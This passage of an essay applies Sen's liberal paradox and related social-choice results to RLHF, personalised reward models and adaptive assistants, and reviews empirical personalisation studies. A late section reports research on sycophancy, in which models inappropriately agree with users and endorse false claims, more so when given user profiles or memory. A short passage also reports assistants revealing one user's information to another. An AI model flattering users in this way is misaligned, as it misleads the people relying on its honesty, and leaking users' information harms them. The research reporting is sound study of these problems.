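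A more promising difference is that Dai and Fleisig give preferences a structure. They describe each option by a list of features and each annotator by a list of weights, and an annotator's score for an option is the sum of its features multiplied by those weights. This rules out some profiles, so the domain is no longer unrestricted. But two features are enough to bring back Sen's cycle. Let the first be whether the output takes a side and the second be its hostility to X, and give A the weights −2 and 1, and B the weights 2 and 1:

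| Output | Takes a side | Hostility to X | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: X is fascist | 1 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| 2: X is not fascist | 1 | −1 | −3 | 1 |
| 3: X is complicated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A dislikes taking sides, B likes it, and both lean mildly against the party. Their scores reproduce the rankings 3 ≻ 1 ≻ 2 and 1 ≻ 2 ≻ 3, respectively. Excluding the paradox would require a much tighter restriction, such as placing all three outputs on a single left-to-right line and letting each annotator prefer only one end or the other.

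The unanimity condition changes more. Since tiny differences in score may not matter, Dai and Fleisig propose adding a margin, ε: if every annotator in the population scores one option more than ε above another, the reward model must do the same. In the table, both annotators score output 1 2 points above output 2. The conflict remains if ε is below 2, but if ε is 2 or more, the requirement no longer applies to this pair, and the model may give output 2, which respects both rights. The margin therefore weakens the Pareto condition, so the model can respect rights whenever the unanimous preference against them is mild. Dai and Fleisig did not propose the margin for this purpose, and someone would still have to choose ε.

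Who supplies the ratings matters most for Sen's result. A representative sample can reproduce the share of users who hold each opinion, but a right belongs to a particular person. If 1,000 annotators stand in for a million users, the other 999,000 have no ranking in the profile, so the rule can't take their preferences into account. Even annotators can't settle comparisons that the developer shows only to others, and the standard reward model doesn't distinguish who made each judgment. Ordinary RLHF thus fails minimal liberalism regardless of Sen's theorem. The theorem matters once a developer tries to add rights to the procedure, because two people's rights may then conflict with what everyone prefers.

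Dai and Fleisig warn that it would be naive to conclude from Arrow's theorem that democracy based on direct public input is untenable. They argue that the conditions we should want depend on what the decision is about. They contrast choosing the best way to explain a maths problem with choosing the best way to discuss a conspiracy theory, and they separate preferences that a developer can personalise from judgments that must affect all users. This distinction creates a difficulty for Mishra's argument, which depends on there being matters that are personal enough to justify a right, yet common enough that everyone must receive the same output. Such matters are hard to find, apart from odd cases such as Ann's medical history.

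### Disclosure and narrow alignment

Most of these objections don't undermine Mishra's call for developers to disclose their voting rules. The table of three groups is enough to support it without either impossibility theorem, because the same ratings can produce different models under different voting rules, and users can't assess a choice of rule that they don't know about.

The case for narrow alignment is weaker. Sen's theorem applies to any group of two or more people, so a model built for a thousand lawyers faces the same impossibility as a model built for everyone. Mishra could reply that the lawyers resemble one another, so the combinations of preferences that produce the conflict are unlikely to arise among them. That may well be true, but it is a claim about their actual preferences, and a developer of a general model may make the same kind of claim about its users. We would then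 need to compare how often conflicts occur in each group. People who agree on one question can also still conflict. In the corrected example, the conflict depends on A and B both preferring output 1 to output 2.

*Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values* uses Mishra's argument against another proposal, Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit's suggestion that AI systems follow broadly shared values, such as avoiding loss of life, and fall back on fundamental rights where people disagree. The essay is right that Sen's theorem can apply to this arrangement. In the corrected party example, the annotators agree about outputs 1 and 2 but disagree about the other two pairs, so agreement settles one comparison and rights settle the other two, which produces a cycle. But a shared value such as avoiding loss of life would run into this problem only if people, by exercising their rights, brought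 about an outcome that everyone considered worse, and the essay gives no example of that. It instead recommends tailoring an AI to each individual. This is narrow alignment with a group of one, and Sen's theorem doesn't apply to it as long as nobody else has a say in what that person's AI does.

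## One answer for everybody or one answer for each user

One model can answer the same question differently for different people, so tailoring an AI to each individual does not require a separate AI for each. Mishra leaves out this possibility because his social states are the model's possible outputs, so each state is a single output that everybody receives.

Suppose for now that a model never varies its answers at random. A model with a *shared answer* returns y(x), which depends only on the question x. A model with a *user-dependent policy* returns y(x, i), which also depends on the user i who asks. If there are m possible outputs, a shared answer allows m social states. With a user-dependent policy, a social state is a list of what each user receives, (y(x, 1), …, y(x, n)), and there are mⁿ such lists for n users. With two outputs and twenty users, a shared answer therefore allows two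 social states, while a user-dependent policy allows over a million.

If a user types "be blunt with me" above her question, or the chatbot stores that request as a setting, the model receives x together with some information about i, and its output can depend on both. Developers can also use information about users in training. Conitzer and colleagues outline a reward model ψ(x, fᵢ, y), where fᵢ is a list of features describing the evaluator, and note that omitting fᵢ gives the standard reward model. They would use it to predict the ratings of many representative people and then combine these into one score, which again produces a shared answer. But a developer could skip that last step and use the features of whoever is asking.

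### When users care only about their own answer

Ana and Ben use the same assistant to comment on their writing. It can be frank (F) or gentle (G) with each of them, so there are four states, FF, FG, GF and GG, where the first letter is Ana's style and the second is Ben's. Ana wants frank comments, Ben wants gentle ones, and neither cares which the other gets. Suppose each is decisive over every pair of states that differ only in their own style. Ana then decides between FF and GF and between FG and GG, while Ben decides between FF and FG and between GF and GG.

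| State | What removes it |
|---|---|
| FF | Ben's right, because he prefers FG |
| FG | Nothing |
| GF | Both rights, and the Pareto condition, because both prefer FG |
| GG | Ana's right, because she prefers FG |

FG satisfies both rights and the Pareto condition. If the assistant had to treat both users alike, only FF and GG would be available. Ana's and Ben's rights would then have to cover the same pair, and together those rights would rule out both states, as with the two neighbours who each have the final say on one fence.

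The example generalises to any number of users and any finite menu of outputs. Suppose each user ranks states only by the output they receive themselves, and let s* be the state in which every user gets their favourite output. A right or the Pareto condition can remove a state only if at least one person prefers another state to it, and nobody prefers another state to s*. So s* survives however many rights the developer grants, and a rule that returns every surviving state always returns at least s*.

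Sen's theorem still stands, because this argument gives up unrestricted domain by assuming that preferences are self-regarding. It also assumes that every combination of outputs is available. If everybody must receive the same output, s* exists only if one output is everybody's favourite. Requiring self-regarding preferences doesn't help in that case, because what Ana receives is the entire social state, so every ranking of the outputs counts as self-regarding. People with purely private tastes can therefore still produce Sen's cycle.

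Giving each user a separate output is not enough by itself. Salles and Zhang, in *Rights Revisited, and Limited*, extend the story of Prude and Lewd to allow both men to read the book, and the rule still has nothing to choose because each man cares about what the other reads. The economist Peter Hammond summarises a more general result of his in an abstract in the University of Warwick's *Social Choice with Individual and Group Rights*. Except in rare special cases, everyone's rights can be respected only if those rights cover independent parts of the social state and nobody minds how other people use theirs. Hammond adds that this is true whether or not the Pareto condition holds.

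### When Ana wants to match and Ben wants to differ

Gibbard's 1974 example, in which rights conflict even without the Pareto condition, also applies to these two users. Suppose Ana now wants the assistant to treat her as it treats Ben, and Ben wants it to treat him differently from Ana. Each still has full rights over their own style.

| State | What removes it |
|---|---|
| FF | Ben's right, because he prefers FG |
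| FG | Ana's right, because she prefers GG |
| GG | Ben's right, because he prefers GF |
| GF | Ana's right, because she prefers FF |

No state is left, even without an appeal to unanimity. Minimal liberalism would avoid this clash by giving Ana and Ben only one pair each. But it is hard to see why Ana should control her own style when Ben's is frank and lose that control when his is gentle. Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Suzumura make this point in a 1992 paper, reprinted in Suzumura's *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures* (2007), using the example of a conformist and a nonconformist who each choose between a white shirt and a blue one.

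Gibbard proposed a narrower right, which Suzumura explains in another paper in the collection. Under it, Ana can insist on frank comments only if she prefers them unconditionally, meaning whatever style Ben has. These rights never conflict with each other. For each user, a finite menu always contains an output to which that user does not unconditionally prefer any other, and if every user gets such an output, no right rules out the resulting list. But Ana and Ben have no enforceable rights in this example, because the style each of them wants depends on the other's. Unconditional rights can also still conflict with the Pareto condition if the users have nosy preferences.

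### Rights as control over one's own choice

Suppose Ana and Ben each have a switch that sets the assistant to frank or gentle for them. Each combination of settings produces exactly one state, so the assistant always has an answer, whatever Ana and Ben prefer. But every state the switches can produce violates somebody's full rights in Sen's sense. Several writers have concluded that Sen's definition misdescribes what a right is. On the alternative view, a right gives a person control over an action or feature of their own, and other people's choices also help determine the social state. Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, trace this view to Robert Nozick, Peter Gärdenfors, Robert Sugden, and Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura.

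The two definitions give Ana different powers. By choosing frank, she can rule out GF and GG, and by choosing gentle, she can rule out FF and FG. In the matching example, full rights in Sen's sense would instead let her rule out FG and GF, the two states in which the styles differ. She can't do that with her own switch, because whether the styles differ also depends on Ben. As Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura argue about the shirts, nobody thinks that choosing one's own clothes includes such a power.

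They also show that being decisive over a single pair can conflict with free choice. Give Ana and Ben these complete rankings, and suppose that neither knows what the other wants or will choose:

- Ana: FF ≻ GG ≻ GF ≻ FG
- Ben: GF ≻ FG ≻ FF ≻ GG

If both are cautious, each will choose the setting whose worst possible result is less bad. Ana chooses gentle to avoid FG, and Ben chooses frank to avoid GG, so the result is GF. Ana prefers FF to GF, so if she is decisive between them, this outcome violates her right in Sen's sense. Yet it is hard to say that she has lost a right, because she set her own switch to gentle and nobody interfered.

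If Ana and Ben are bold instead, and each aims for the state they like best, both will choose frank. The result is FF, although their preferences have not changed. A social choice rule must return the same states whenever the preference profile is the same, so an assistant with switches is not a social choice rule over these preferences. Pattanaik and Xu draw a similar conclusion about personal rights in general. This matters for the first step of Mishra's argument. Even if training on people's feedback is a social choice, a user's setting can determine what she receives afterwards, and Sen's theorem does not directly apply to such a system.

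Much of the trouble comes from uncertainty about the other person. If Ana knows that Ben's style can only be frank, she will use her switch to pick whichever of FF and GF she prefers. Pattanaik and Xu therefore find no conflict between free choice and a weaker condition that makes Ana decisive between FF and GF only when no other states are available. But a rule can meet this weaker condition through the loophole Geist calls "cheating", so the condition can't replace Ana's switch.

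A referee of the shirt paper objected that Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura had left out other rights, such as a right to conform and a right to be different. They replied that the right to be different normally means that nobody may penalise people for dressing differently, and doesn't guarantee that people will succeed in being different. Ana can likewise have a right to try to match Ben. To guarantee a match, she would need control of his switch, and then he would not have the same right as she does.

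The control view also distinguishes between two kinds of adaptive model. One has a switch that Ana can set, while the other guesses from her earlier messages that she likes frankness and gives it to her without asking. If the guess is right, both models give her frank comments and respect her right in Sen's sense, but only the switch gives her control. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura, citing Sen, make the same point about a man who would always choose vegetarian food but has no choice, because someone else feeds him vegetarian meals. The second model can avoid this problem by letting Ana override its guess.

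Control does not cover everything we might mean by a right. Sen argued that some rights don't involve direct control, such as a Hindu's right to cremation, which other people have to carry out. Pattanaik and Xu point out that the right to choose a religion would lose much of its value if an employer could dismiss people for their choice. A description of who can do what will miss this protection unless it includes motives, because the employer may still dismiss people for other reasons. Ana's switch also protects her less if her manager can see its position and hold it against her.

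Someone also has to decide which settings to offer. In a reply to the shirt paper, quoted in *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights* (Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara, 2003), Sen argued that the difference between the two approaches depends on how society decides which actions to permit. A developer who offers only frank and gentle comments has already decided for users who wanted sarcasm. Gotoh and colleagues add that the writers who defined rights as control did not claim to remove the conflict with unanimity, and that later work found versions of Sen's result for their definition too. So users can always control their own settings, but another outcome might still suit all of them better.

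### One adaptive model or several narrow ones

Mishra's remedy is to build models for particular groups. Suppose a developer builds several and assigns each user i to a group g(i). The user then receives that group's model's answer, y₍g(i)₎(x). The result is again a list with one output for each user. A single adaptive model can produce the same list by setting y(x, i) equal to y₍g(i)₎(x). If Ana uses a frank model and Ben uses a gentle one, the social state is FG, as it would be if one model adapted to both of them.

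Sen's theorem applies to social states, regardless of how many models produce them. If people's rights and shared preferences rule out FG when one model produces it, they also rule it out when two models do. Mishra's remedy therefore avoids the theorem no better than an adaptive model does. He could reply that each narrow model serves its own society, so outsiders' preferences about it don't count. But a developer can apply the same rule to a single model by letting only Ana decide what she receives.

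With narrow models, everyone in a group also still gets the same answer. A developer with two models can offer at most two answers to a question, so if three users each want a different answer, at least one will be disappointed. An adaptive model can in principle give any combination of answers that a family of narrow models can, and many that the family can't. Narrow models may still perform better in practice, but Sen's theorem gives no reason to expect this.

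Conitzer and colleagues weigh the case for several AIs without relying on Sen's theorem. They imagine a group that disagrees about where to have dinner. The group can split up rather than drag a minority to a restaurant they really dislike. Developers could likewise divide people in advance, for instance by building a system for each country from its own citizens' feedback. They could also collect everyone's feedback first and then look for groups in it. People who feel that an existing system serves them badly might pool their resources to build another.

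Conitzer and colleagues argue, however, that having several AIs might divide people unnecessarily, as splitting up for dinner can. The division may also not fit existing institutions. If the US federal government wants a system that affects all its citizens, adopting two would amount to splitting the country in two. Finally, AIs with different goals may come into conflict when they interact, a risk that diners at separate restaurants don't face. They suggest that it may be best to avoid having several AIs with competing goals, or at least to design them so that conflict is less likely.

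These objections don't clearly favour one adaptive model. Giving every user different answers could divide people more finely than giving each country its own model. The risk of conflict comes from different goals rather than different models, so two copies of one model could also clash if one negotiated for Ana and the other for Ben. A single model doesn't have to sort people into fixed groups, though, since it can treat Ana like her compatriots on one question and like her fellow novelists on another.

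### What "Mission Impossible" rules out

Habib and colleagues claim in a 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) paper that no single policy can achieve universal moral alignment. They write the policy as π(a | c), the probability that the model takes action a in context c, and call it universally aligned in c if every group accepts every action the model might take there.

The proof starts from three assumptions: each group has a consistent set of moral judgments, at least two groups disagree about at least one action in some context, and the model cannot satisfy everyone by refusing to act. The second assumption is too weak, because groups that disagree about one action may still agree that another is acceptable. The proof needs a context in which no action is acceptable to every group. The model must do something in that context, and some group will reject whatever it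 does. Strict Intolerance, under which each group accepts only its own favourite action, is an extreme case of this condition.

The formula for the third assumption is also too weak, because it requires only that at least one group accept each action the model might take. A polite refusal that every group accepts would meet this requirement and make the policy universally aligned, which the assumption was meant to prevent.

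Suppose the context includes the user's group, so that the policy becomes π(a | c, g). Under Strict Intolerance, the model can take each group's favourite action whenever a member of that group asks. If groups judge only what their own members receive, this one policy always satisfies every group. The result for the softer version also no longer holds, because each group gets an action it values at 1, which meets any allowed threshold.

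The definitions allow the context to include the user. Habib and colleagues' roadmap for future work includes "user embeddings", numerical summaries of users, and expert models for particular groups. Their abstract describes groups that disagree about the same pairs of context and action. But once the user is part of the context, frank comments for Ana and frank comments for Ben are different pairs, so Ana can accept one and Ben can reject the other without disagreeing.

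But a group may also judge what the model does for members of other groups. If one group thinks it is wrong for an AI to write gambling advertisements for anybody, the model can't satisfy both that group and one that rejects everything except the advertisements. The theorem then still applies even when the context includes the user. This could well happen with moral judgments, because people who think something is wrong often think it is wrong for others too. Including the user does remove the impossibility for matters like Ana's and Ben's preferred styles.

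### Answers that vary at random

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so two users who ask the same question may get different answers even if the model has no information about them. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that this may be useful for controversial questions, because any one answer will leave out relevant considerations and always giving the same one may therefore be unfair.

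But random variation does not by itself respect Ana's and Ben's preferences. Suppose the assistant is frank with probability p, whoever is asking. Ana gets what she wants with probability p and Ben with probability 1 − p, so raising one user's chances lowers the other's by the same amount. If p is ½ and the assistant draws separately for each user, FG, which suits both, occurs a quarter of the time, and so does GF, which suits neither. The chance that Ana gets frank comments on ten questions in a row is 1 in 1,024. If she had a right in Sen's sense, she would never get gentle comments when frank ones were available. A user-dependent policy can give both her and Ben what they want every time.

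Habib and colleagues' even split is a lottery of this kind. They derive it from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that reasonable voting rules sometimes reward people for misreporting their preferences. The theorem does not imply that a model should choose among the groups' favourite actions with equal probability.

Random answers are more useful if users can reject them and ask again. If each answer has probability p of being frank, Ana will need 1/p attempts on average to get a frank one, which is two if p is ½ and twenty if p is 0.05. Asking again gives her some control over her own outcome, but users with rare tastes have to ask the most times, and they have no control if the model never produces what they want.

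Conitzer and colleagues also suggest picking several representative answers and listing them all in one response. For a question about politics, this could give every user a fair overview. It would not work for the two students reading the novel, because a response with both versions of a passage would show the slurs to the student who asked not to see them.

### Outcomes that users have to share

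Sometimes an assistant can't give each user a separate answer. If it posts one comment on Ana and Ben's joint draft in a group conversation, both of them read the same words. FG and GF are no longer available, and the conflict over a shared answer returns even though each still cares only about the comments they receive. The same thing happens when an AI agent, a system that can take actions such as editing files, works in a folder that Ana and Ben share. It can't delete a file for Ana and keep it for Ben unless it makes a second copy.

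Gotoh and colleagues describe a social state as a list of everyone's actions, and note that some lists are impossible. In their example, Ann can't marry Edwin while Edwin remains single. They therefore separate private matters, such as the colour of a shirt, from matters in which people's actions depend on one another. Many of an AI agent's tasks involve both. When an agent deletes a file that Ana and Ben share, each of them can choose how it explains the deletion, frankly for Ana and gently for Ben, but the file is gone for both.

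A matter may not be private even if every combination of actions is possible. Gotoh and colleagues give the example of a smoker and a non-smoker in a public space. The smoker can smoke or not, the non-smoker can consent or not, and all four combinations can occur. Yet it would be odd to let the smoker alone decide, because the non-smoker has to breathe the air. Society has to decide whether to protect free smoking or clean air before either person can exercise a right. Similarly, in a shared workspace, Ana's agent may be able to overwrite Ben's paragraphs whether or not he agrees. Giving each of them a switch for their own agent does not settle whether Ana's agent should be allowed to change those paragraphs.

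## How well one model adapts to different users

A single model can in principle give Ana frank comments and Ben gentle ones, but it needs a way to learn what each of them wants. Ordinary RLHF discards much of that information when it pools everyone's comparisons.

### What pooling loses

Suppose 100 annotators each compare a frank comment with a gentle one, and 60 choose the frank one. A standard reward model scores frank comments higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. It would learn the same gap from 100 undecided annotators who each had a 60% chance of choosing the frank one. A mostly frank model might suit the undecided group well enough, but it gives 40 people in the divided group the style they like less. A developer can't tell from the pooled scores which group the annotators resemble.

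Reinforcement learning can then exaggerate the majority's preference. If the model starts out equally likely to be frank or gentle, and λ is the weight of the penalty for moving away from that starting point, the best policy is frank with odds of 1.5^(1/λ) to 1. With λ = 1, it is frank 60% of the time, which matches the share of annotators who preferred frankness. With λ = 0.1, it is frank more than 98% of the time. No value of λ makes it frank with the 60 people who prefer frankness and gentle with the other 40, because the score doesn't depend on the user.

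Pooling can also hide how much people care. Suppose we could measure each person's satisfaction, or utility, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Group | Utility of frank comments | Utility of gentle comments |
|---|---|---|
| 60 people | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 40 people | 0 | 1 |

Frank comments win a vote by 60 to 40, but their average utility is only 0.36, compared with 0.70 for gentle ones.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how large this kind of loss can get. They divide the highest average utility any single policy could achieve by the average utility of the policy a training method produces. The method's *distortion* is the largest value of this ratio over all possible populations of users. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best average utility a single policy could. In the example, a method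 that chooses frank comments has a ratio of 0.70/0.36, or about 1.9, so its distortion is at least that high.

In their model, a user with utilities u(y) and u(z) prefers output y to output z with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(z))), where β measures how reliably people choose what they like better. Some unreliability helps the comparisons reflect how strongly people feel. If β is 5 in the example, the 60 people who slightly prefer frank comments choose them only 62% of the time, while the other 40 almost always choose gentle ones. Gentle comments then win about 62% of all comparisons. Once β exceeds about 16, the 60 choose frank comments often enough for frank comments to win.

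Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)) when there are many possible outputs. For large β this is roughly β/2. Their proof uses a small minority who get high utility from one output and none from the rest. Everyone else gets no utility from that output and a tiny amount from each of the others. If β is 10, the tiny utility is 0.01 and the minority is about 5% of users, then users' choices split evenly between any two outputs. The minority's favourite has five times the average utility of any other output, but even unlimited data of this kind would not identify it.

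They compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), the method that does best in their analysis. NLHF treats training as a game between two policies, in which a policy scores a point whenever people prefer its output. It looks for a policy that no permitted rival can beat on average. For large β, the guarantees are roughly as follows:

| Method | If the policy may change freely | If it must stay near its starting point |
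|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Distortion between β and β²/4 | Can grow exponentially with β |
| NLHF | β/2 | β/2 |

Direct preference optimisation has the same distortion as RLHF in this model. The exponential loss can arise when one very popular output appears in most of the comparisons. The reward model then fits those comparisons well but misranks the rarely compared outputs. If the model being trained must stay near a starting point that almost never produces the popular output, training can only choose among the misranked ones. For some ways of pairing outputs, RLHF's distortion cannot be bounded by any function of β alone.

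NLHF can't help the 40 people in the example, because with only two styles it also chooses the one that wins more comparisons. Its guarantee concerns the best shared policy, which may still leave many users dissatisfied. If each group got its favourite style, average utility would be 0.76, higher than any shared policy can achieve.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method for learning one policy that responds to users according to which groups they belong to, and the groups may overlap. The method matches the best possible distortion guarantee for every group at once, with each group's result measured against the best single policy for that group. The researchers tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person in training. Distortion in the worst-off group, where lower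 is better, averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which learns one policy for everybody. Serving coffees at random scored 1.12, so it was also better than NLHF for the worst-off group. The researchers chose the groups partly by looking at a sample of the data, which may make the method look better than it is, and group membership helps only if it carries information about people's tastes.

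The lower bound of Gölz and colleagues is also an impossibility theorem, but it is unrelated to Sen's. It concerns what a developer can learn from a few comparisons, whereas Sen's theorem assumes that everyone's ranking is known. Many comparisons from the same person would reveal that person's utilities well enough to remove the loss, but they would not resolve Sen's conflict.

### Four ways to adapt one model

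The simplest way to adapt a model to a user is to add an instruction to the prompt, such as "be frank", which leaves the model's internal numbers, or weights, unchanged. How well this works depends on the model. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) tried to steer several models towards or away from 32 values, using prompts that ranged from "strongly values" to "strongly rejects". Grok-4 and Gemini-2.5 shifted a lot in both directions, while Phi-4 and Claude-4 shifted little, especially when the prompt told them to reject a value.

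An instruction to answer like a particular group can change a model's answers a lot without bringing them closer to the group's. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes checking whether the answers do get closer. Suppose 70% of a group prefer gentle comments, and a model is gentle half the time by default. If the instruction makes the model gentle every time, its distance from the group grows from 20 percentage points to 30.

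Stored memory saves Ana from repeating herself. The system summarizes her past conversations in a short text about her and adds it to her later questions. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaMem-v2*, trained a model to write such a text in steps, each time reading the next chunk of conversation with the previous memory and writing a new one. After eight chunks, the model answers the user's question from the last memory alone. The memory can hold about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a sixteenth of the length of the full history. One example memory records an interest in photography and a mild pollen allergy. Users can read and correct a memory of this kind.

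The third method is a reward model that, like the one Conitzer and colleagues outline, uses information about Ana to score a possible answer to a question. The developer can use the score to choose among several answers or to train the language model. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) and *LoRe* (2025) build the score as Dai and Fleisig describe, from a few shared components of an answer and each user's weights for them. The developer learns the components from many people and then needs only a few weights for each new user. If the only component measures frankness, Ana might have a weight of 1 and Ben a weight of −1, so it ranks the comments in opposite orders for them. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) notes that a single component whose weights can't be negative can't represent a user who dislikes what another likes.

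The fourth method gives each user a small adapter, a set of extra weights that modifies the model without changing its original weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) does this by adding the product of two thin matrices to a large one. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as the matrix. Ana's adapter is usually trained on examples from her. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) avoids this training by using a second network that produces her adapter from a description of her in one pass. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) compares both versions with a single adapter trained on all users, which any useful personal adapter should beat.

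All four methods give a user-dependent policy in the sense of the previous section, within the limits the developer sets. Developers can also combine them, for example by using a user's stored memory to produce an adapter.

### Results with real and simulated users

Some of the most encouraging results come from studies in which people first showed the system what they liked. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, 28 volunteers each compared pairs of answers to 30 prompts. The system learned each person's preferences from the first 15 comparisons. In the other 15, the volunteers chose between GPT-4o's answer and a version of it adapted to them. They preferred the adapted answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

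*FSPO* (2025) reports a similar result from 50 participants and 11 questions. The participants chose between pairs of answers, and the model then received those choices as examples. Its personalised answers beat the original model's answers in 68% of comparisons, and beat those of a model with ordinary fine-tuning on varied viewpoints in 72%. Both studies are small, and in both the general answer still won about a third of the time.

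Models do worse when they have to work out preferences that people never state. Jiang and colleagues created 1,000 fictional users with long chat histories and wrote 5,000 test questions. A user might reveal a favourite food while asking for help with an email. Each multiple-choice question had four reasonable answers, only one of which suited the user, so random guessing would score 25%. GPT-5-Chat scored 46% with the whole history available. A much smaller model that Jiang and colleagues had trained to keep a memory scored 55%. This suggests that the right training can matter more than model size, although they trained and tested their model on the same kind of artificial data.

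In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), Zhang, Liu and August found much less benefit from personalisation with real conversations. They collected 550 conversations from 50 users and tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For the final test, they gave the models only the facts about a user that human annotators had judged relevant to the question. Three annotators then compared each personalised answer with a generic one, and judged 54.6% of the personalised answers to be no better. Even the best models' answers averaged only slightly above the neutral point on a five-point scale, and for some models personalisation made the answers worse.

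The annotators were judging for strangers, however, and agreed with one another only moderately. A user might value an adaptation that someone else would not. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that users should ideally judge for themselves, as in the study with 28 volunteers. That study also had direct evidence of what people liked, so it is unclear how much of the difference between the two studies comes from better information and how much from asking the users themselves.

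Reward models have trouble with individual tastes too. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 2,830 questions, each from a different user. For each question, one answer met the user's requirements and the other was designed to avoid them. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had no information about the users and picked the right answer at most 76% of the time in any of the three subject areas. Guessing would score 50%. Reward models built for personalisation scored between 49% and 68%, although Ma and colleagues had to adapt them to a test with only one question per user.

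Adding users' raw histories made general reward models less accurate. When a separate step first turned each history into a list of likely requirements, the models regained the lost accuracy and often exceeded their original scores. Even the scores without histories may overstate how well the models recognise personal taste, because human raters also found the rejected answers somewhat less helpful in general.

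### Too little evidence about a person

Sen's theorem needs two people with rights and takes everyone's ranking as given. It therefore can't explain a failure that could happen to an assistant's only user, or one that would disappear if the developer knew everyone's ranking. A failure caused by a shortage of data fits both descriptions, so the theorem can't explain it.

Developers often know very little about each user. In *LoRe*'s experiments with PRISM, a dataset of people's preferences among chatbot answers, the average user supplied fewer than four training examples. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) also uses a dataset that has about 3,750 labelled pairs per person but covers only 40 people.

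A few examples can mislead a model about a user's preferences. If Ana chooses frank comments 70% of the time, there is a 22% chance that most of her first three choices will be gentle. With 15 choices, the chance falls to 5%. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* tested two methods on artificial data with known user preferences, and the better one still matched about half the users to somebody else's preferences. *LoRe*'s accuracy on new users rose steadily as it received more examples, as we would expect if the errors came from missing information.

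Collecting more information takes users' time. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), 21 computer scientists tried a personalised research assistant and corrected its profiles of them. Checking the profiles took about 45 minutes of a 90-minute session. Few people would spend that long before asking for help with an email, so a developer may have to accept some mistakes even when the method could learn from better data.

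### Guesses from group traits

A model that knows little about Ana may assume her preferences are typical of people like her. Jiang and colleagues gave their fictional users preferences that matched demographic stereotypes, contradicted them or were neutral. Across the models tested, accuracy was 48.9% for stereotypical preferences, 41.6% for neutral ones and 33.0% for those that contradicted the stereotype. So results were worst for people with unusual tastes for their group, whom personalisation should help most.

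Models also infer too much from single requests. Zhang and colleagues describe a model that inferred a user "is learning French" from one request for a translation. In another case, a model treated the five years of marketing experience in a fictional cover letter as the user's own. Even accurate facts about a user can be irrelevant. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an explanation of two measures of national income that mentioned the user's background as a retired police officer.

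These failures look like engineering limits because fairly simple fixes reduce some of them. In a small test, Zhang and colleagues used a second model to flag poorly supported claims about users and sent those claims back for revision. The share of claims that human annotators accepted rose from 58% to over 90%. Training a small model to judge which facts were relevant to a question raised the share of its selected facts that humans also considered relevant from 27% to 61%. A stereotype can also mislead a model that has only one user, so Sen's theorem does not explain that failure.

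### Flattery

An assistant that knows what Ana believes can also tell her what she wants to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models messages designed to invite agreement, with and without a profile of the fictional user who had sent them. They counted only inappropriate agreement, such as endorsing a false claim. Placing the sender's profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

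A conversation with a different fictional user also raised sycophancy, while a long analytical text on general topics slightly lowered it. So the effect doesn't depend entirely on information about the particular user. The way a system stores information may also matter. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found more sycophancy in models with memory systems than in models that simply read the earlier chat, and traced much of the increase to the step that extracts memories.

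The effects of personalisation vary with the model and its role. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested nine models and found that personalisation generally made them more emotionally supportive. It also made them more willing to challenge users' assumptions when giving advice, but less willing when acting as a social peer. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that sycophancy did not increase in every model, and argues that a model can adapt to people without mirroring their opinions.

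Human feedback seems to explain only part of the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets in which people compared answers. In one, HH-RLHF, the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the rejected one did in 35.5% of pairs and less in 24.9%. In another, Community Alignment, the figures were almost equal, at 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

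Flattery is harder to classify as an engineering limit. If Ana wants honest criticism and gets praise, the system has failed to give her an answer that was available. But if she prefers praise, a system that flatters her is doing what she wants, and better engineering can't settle whether it should serve her present wishes or her longer-term interests. This question about what it means to respect a preference arises even if Ana is the only user, so Sen's theorem doesn't apply to it.

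### Disclosure between users

An assistant that remembers Ana may reveal something about her to Ben. This differs from what *PersistBench* (2026) calls cross-domain leakage, in which, for example, an assistant lets what it remembers about Ana's health influence its answer to her question about money. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) found that dividing each user's memory into separate topics reduced cross-domain leakage by an average of 8% across seven models. Separating Ana's topics doesn't by itself stop the assistant from revealing her information to Ben.

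*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of earlier research, describes shared voice assistants that could reveal one person's sensitive remarks when someone else asked a question. It also found that deleting information from a shared memory did not always remove it for every user.

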